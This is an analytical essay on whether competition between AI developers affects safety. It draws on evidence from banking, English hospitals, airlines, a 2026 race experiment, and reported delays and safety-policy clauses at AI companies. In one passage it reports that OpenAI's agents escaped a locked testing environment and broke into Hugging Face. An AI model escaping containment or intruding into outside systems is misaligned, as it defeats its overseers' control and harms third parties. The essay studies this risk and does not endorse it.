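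Comparing concentrated markets with less concentrated ones gives weaker evidence than studying a change in the law, because the markets may differ in many other ways. Concentration is also a poor measure of competition. When American states let in banks from other states, banks faced more competition, yet the industry became more concentrated. But studies of that change also disagree, since an earlier one found that banks had fewer bad loans afterwards.

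In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. They found little relationship overall between competition and stability, and the estimates varied systematically with how researchers defined the two.

Keeley's argument weakens the case for some antimonopoly remedies. A cap on profits would reduce the reward for winning an AI race, but it would also reduce what a developer loses if a scandal or an accident destroys its business. The argument doesn't favor leaving the three leading developers as they are now, either. A bank keeps its future profits by surviving, but a developer that expects the winner to take most of the market may think it has to take big risks to have any future profits.

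### Hospitals and airlines

The best evidence that competition improves care comes from English public hospitals. The effect is hard to measure because the reasons some areas have more hospitals may also affect the quality of those hospitals. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) uses electoral politics to get around this problem. The government rarely closes hospitals where it expects a close election, so those areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality.

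An extra rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. People having heart attacks seldom choose their hospital, so competition for other patients seems to have improved care for heart attack patients too.

A 2006 reform in England let patients choose their hospital while the government set the prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) found that, after the reform, patients were less likely to die where hospitals faced more competition.

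Competition among English hospitals had the opposite result in the 1990s, when they competed mainly on price and buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, compared hospitals by the number of others within 30 minutes' drive. Those with more nearby competitors had higher death rates from heart attacks but shorter waiting times. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had reduced waiting times, which were easy to see, while neglecting aspects of quality that were not measured.

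The 2006 reform did not help every patient. *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that hospitals with more rivals gave worse care for hip and knee replacements, probably because the fixed price left hospitals with larger losses on these operations and so with little wish to attract more patients for them.

Research on airlines also links safety to a firm's finances. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones had more accidents, especially if they were smaller. But US flying kept getting safer after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, perhaps partly because safety regulators stayed in place and a crash harms an airline's own crew and passengers.

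### Why the results differ

| Setting | Who could be harmed | What buyers could judge | Price | More competition led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | People who breathe the air | Whether the garage was lenient | Fixed | Less care |
| American banks, 1987–95 | Depositors, insurers and borrowers as well as owners | Little about risk | Mostly free | More risk |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Patients | Waiting times, but little about quality | Negotiated | More heart-attack deaths |
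| English hospitals after 2006, heart attacks | Patients | More about quality | Fixed | Fewer deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006, hips and knees | Patients | More about quality | Fixed, with larger losses | Worse care |

Competition improved care when patients bore the harm, buyers had some way to compare hospitals, and the price made extra patients profitable. Care got worse in the cases that lacked one of these conditions. Five cases cannot prove that these conditions explain the difference, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly argues that analysts have to establish the effect of competition separately in each setting.

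Fixed prices alone do not make competing firms safer. They push companies to compete on quality, but quality means whatever the customer wants, which could be a good chance of recovery for a patient or a passed emissions test for the owner of a polluting car.

In New York, strict testing rules also failed to stop garages from becoming more lenient when rivals opened nearby, even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010 and took away 66 garages' licences that year.

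Customers of AI companies notice some safety faults, but they cannot see how likely a model is to escape control, and most of the victims would be strangers to them. For that risk, the AI market looks more like the market for emissions testing than the one for heart surgery, although few AI customers want a dangerous model the way drivers want a lenient emissions test.

All these industries also differ from AI in how often things go wrong. Hospitals treat thousands of heart attacks a year, so managers and regulators can notice when deaths rise and correct the cause. An AI developer may skimp on precautions against a catastrophe for years without visible results. Competition cannot reward a company for avoiding a disaster that has never happened, so the good results from hospitals probably apply to AI less well than the bad results from garages.

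### An experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

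Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

The odds that a player chose unsafe development were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

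This fits the racing models, in which a competitor that is behind is tempted to cut corners. But the researchers found the patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment cannot show whether fewer competitors would be safer. Players responded to their opponents' safe choices as well as unsafe ones, which gives some support to agreements between rivals.

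### Signs of haste at AI companies

People who have worked at AI companies say that competition affects safety. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human intentions until May 2024 and wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another departing OpenAI safety researcher wrote that even a responsible developer faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, and that this "pushes all to speed up". Both knew the company well, but people who resign over safety are probably among the most worried.

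The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. The people it interviewed blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The shorter tests may be just as thorough, but outsiders cannot check this.

Some companies' safety policies also let them change their safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous, and the April 2025 version lets the company adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of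 severe harm.

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. The company reasoned that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk if a careless rival had already created a serious danger.

That reasoning is fairly sound for misuse, since a second weak model may not help a terrorist much. It does not work for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system adds another chance of catastrophe.

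Clauses like these also mean that each additional rival might give a company grounds to relax its rules. If it relaxes them, other companies may then have grounds to do the same.

### Restraint at AI companies

Developers have also held back while competing hard. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and that Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

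In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing work on a model specifically for that reason. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after extra safety testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattack, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

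Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. One company's cautious release may have made it easier for the other to be cautious, as the race-to-the-top argument predicts.

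Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI had also delayed an open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025, the second time to run more safety tests, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

These episodes show that firms can exercise restraint despite competition. The Astra delay is especially striking because OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic, and the racing models predict that companies in that position will cut corners. But nobody knows how long OpenAI would have waited without rivals.

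Competition was not the only influence on OpenAI either. In June the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect the government to intervene if it released a dangerous one. Government scrutiny may make a company careful regardless of how many rivals it has.

A company has reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety and to keep quiet about a test it cut short. Former staff and journalists tend to report the shortened tests. Counting the known cases would therefore give a poor estimate of how often companies delay models or cut tests short.

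Most of the documented delays also concern release. Delaying release helps prevent misuse, because customers cannot misuse a model they do not have. It does less against loss of control, which can happen before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. The pause in training after that incident is better evidence of restraint on development, although Altman did not call it a lasting slowdown. A short pause after an embarrassing accident is consistent with what the employees wrote in July, that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing down alone.

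### What nobody has measured

Researchers have not yet measured how safety work at frontier developers changes when a rival gets closer, and formal models cannot replace those measurements. In Gan's model, three racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. But Gan set the strength of competition so that each developer would use half its computing power for capability research. The model's results depend on that assumption, so they cannot be evidence that competition makes real developers use that much.

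A direct test would compare how long developers tested each model, and how much computing power they gave to safety, in the months before and after a rival took the lead. This would require internal dates and budgets, which the outside evaluators that Amodei wants in every frontier company could collect. With only three leading developers, though, it would take many releases to separate the effect of competition from other changes.

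Evidence about a monopoly in frontier AI is scarcer still, because no company has kept one for long. Several rivals matched OpenAI's GPT-4 within two years of its release. The closest comparison is the nineteenth-century towns with a single bank. Those banks were safer when it was harder for new banks to enter, but each was a small business under national law, and its owners lost their money if it failed. A single developer of the most powerful AI might have far more influence over the government meant to restrain it.
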